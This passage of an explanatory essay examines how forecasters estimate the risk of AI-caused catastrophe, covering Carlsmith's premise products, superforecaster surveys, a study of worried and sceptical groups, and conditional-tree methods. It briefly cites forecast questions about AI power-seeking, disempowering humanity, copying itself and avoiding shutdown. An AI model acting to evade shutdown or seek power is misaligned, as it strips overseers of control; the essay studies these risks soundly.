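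Multiplying a group's median estimates for each premise can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's own product, even if every forecaster does the arithmetic correctly. This is because the person with the median estimate for one premise may have an extreme estimate for another. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first gives 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But the three products are 18%, 18% and 4%, and their median is 18%. If the three had instead given 10% and 90%, 50% and 50%, and 90% and 10%, the medians would multiply to 25% and the median product would be 9%.

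Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a complete set of estimates. The median estimates for each step multiply to 9.6%, but the median of the reviewers' individual products is 3.5%. A gap between two such numbers is therefore not enough to show a mistake in conditioning.

Good Judgment's survey described the multiple-stage objection to the superforecasters and asked whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would give the whole outcome directly, and if so, in which direction. The totals they gave are a partial answer. Excluding unclear answers and one forecaster whose figures average two sets, 17 people gave six probabilities and a definite total. For 13 of them, the total equals the product, allowing for rounding.

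Three of the other four gave a total above their product, as the objection predicts. One had a product of 2.8% and a total of 5%. The other two had products of 0.007% and 0.4% but totals of 5% and 15%, and each total equals that forecaster's answer for premise 5, disempowerment. These two may have read premise 5 as the overall chance of disempowerment, in which case their gaps come from the wording of the conditions and not from a bias in multiplying. The fourth person's total was 12%, below their product of 16%.

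The 13 matching totals are weak evidence against the objection. People who had just multiplied six numbers could easily have entered the product as their total without making a separate judgement. A better test would ask one group for the total first and another group for the steps first.

The superforecasters' products are as uneven as the reviewers'. Among the 20 superforecasters who gave a probability for every premise in 2022, the average product is 1.5%, and the product of the average probabilities for each premise is 0.9%. Two people account for 80% of the sum of the 20 products.

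The superforecasters' numbers are also evidence that their answers don't all come from one general attitude to AI. In May 2023 they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. For the last three, their probabilities multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They expected powerful planners that are hard to align, but also expected people to cope with them. Their total alone would have made them look unconcerned about alignment.

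Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters about it. Replacing the group's 40% with his 95% raises the product of its estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%, so he and the group still differ mainly over whether AI systems would do great damage and whether people would regain control. He reported that the exercise made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not change it much, because he found few of the written arguments persuasive and had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers.

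The group also answered a question with fewer steps. Assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, it gave a 6% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. It gave that assumption a 40% chance, so the combined probability is 2.4%. This is higher than both 0.2% and 1%, but the deadline is 130 years later, which could also explain the difference. The group's 40% for artificial general intelligence by 2070 is also hard to reconcile with its 80% for APS systems by the same date. It is unclear whether the definitions differ enough to justify a factor of two.

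### Long arguments and the search for decisive evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why such disagreements last. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. At the start, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the worried group and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side could also summarise the other's case well.

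The groups agreed about capability. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human ability, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements mainly concern links C and D, as do those between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

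The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the worried group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction. A sceptic who thinks that long arguments usually contain a hidden mistake may allow for it by slightly lowering the conditional probability of every step, which would greatly reduce the product. It would be clearer to apply that doubt once, as a separate judgement about how far to trust the whole argument.

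A commenter on the project noticed that the worried group's summary of its own position began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' summary of that position left this claim out. So each side could see the other as relying on a long chain of steps, leading to disaster in the worried group's case and to survival in the sceptics' case.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The sceptics cared more about demonstrations of harm or power-seeking, and the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research,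 so an answer that changed one group's forecasts might not change the other's.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a more systematic way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what probability they would give extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

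Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step only for cases where the previous one is true. In a conditional tree, forecasters also estimate it for cases where the previous one is false, so one can calculate how strongly two claims depend on each other and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1% and of a serious power-seeking incident at 10%, and says that such an incident would raise their estimate of extinction to 4%. If the incident doesn't happen, their estimate has to fall to about 0.67%, because 10% × 4% + 90% × 0.67% ≈ 1%. Saying that it would stay at 1% would be inconsistent with their other answers.

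McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by expected change in belief, which depends on how likely the event is and how much it would change a forecaster's belief. The most informative question for the superforecasters was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the response would be ineffective. It had 6.3% of the value of knowing for certain whether extinction would occur. A question about whether developers would have to destroy or disable a power-seeking system by 2050 had 1.6%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

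The sample was small, and the forecasters had to make quick judgements about remote and unlikely events. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the comparison can't separate forecasting skill from prior opinion. The highest-ranked question is still informative because it covers both harm and a failed response. A large disaster would bear on premise 4, and an ineffective response to it would also bear on premise 5, where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree most.

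The events in such questions can also depend on one another. McCaslin and colleagues allow for some of this by describing their trees as simplified Bayesian networks, in which an event's likelihood could depend on an earlier event. The Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how strongly the questions in its 2023 project were correlated. It notes that if METR finds power-seeking, it is also more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI systems by itself. Someone who raised their estimate for each finding separately could count the same underlying fact twice. To avoid this, a survey would have to ask what people would believe if both things happened, if only one did and if neither did.
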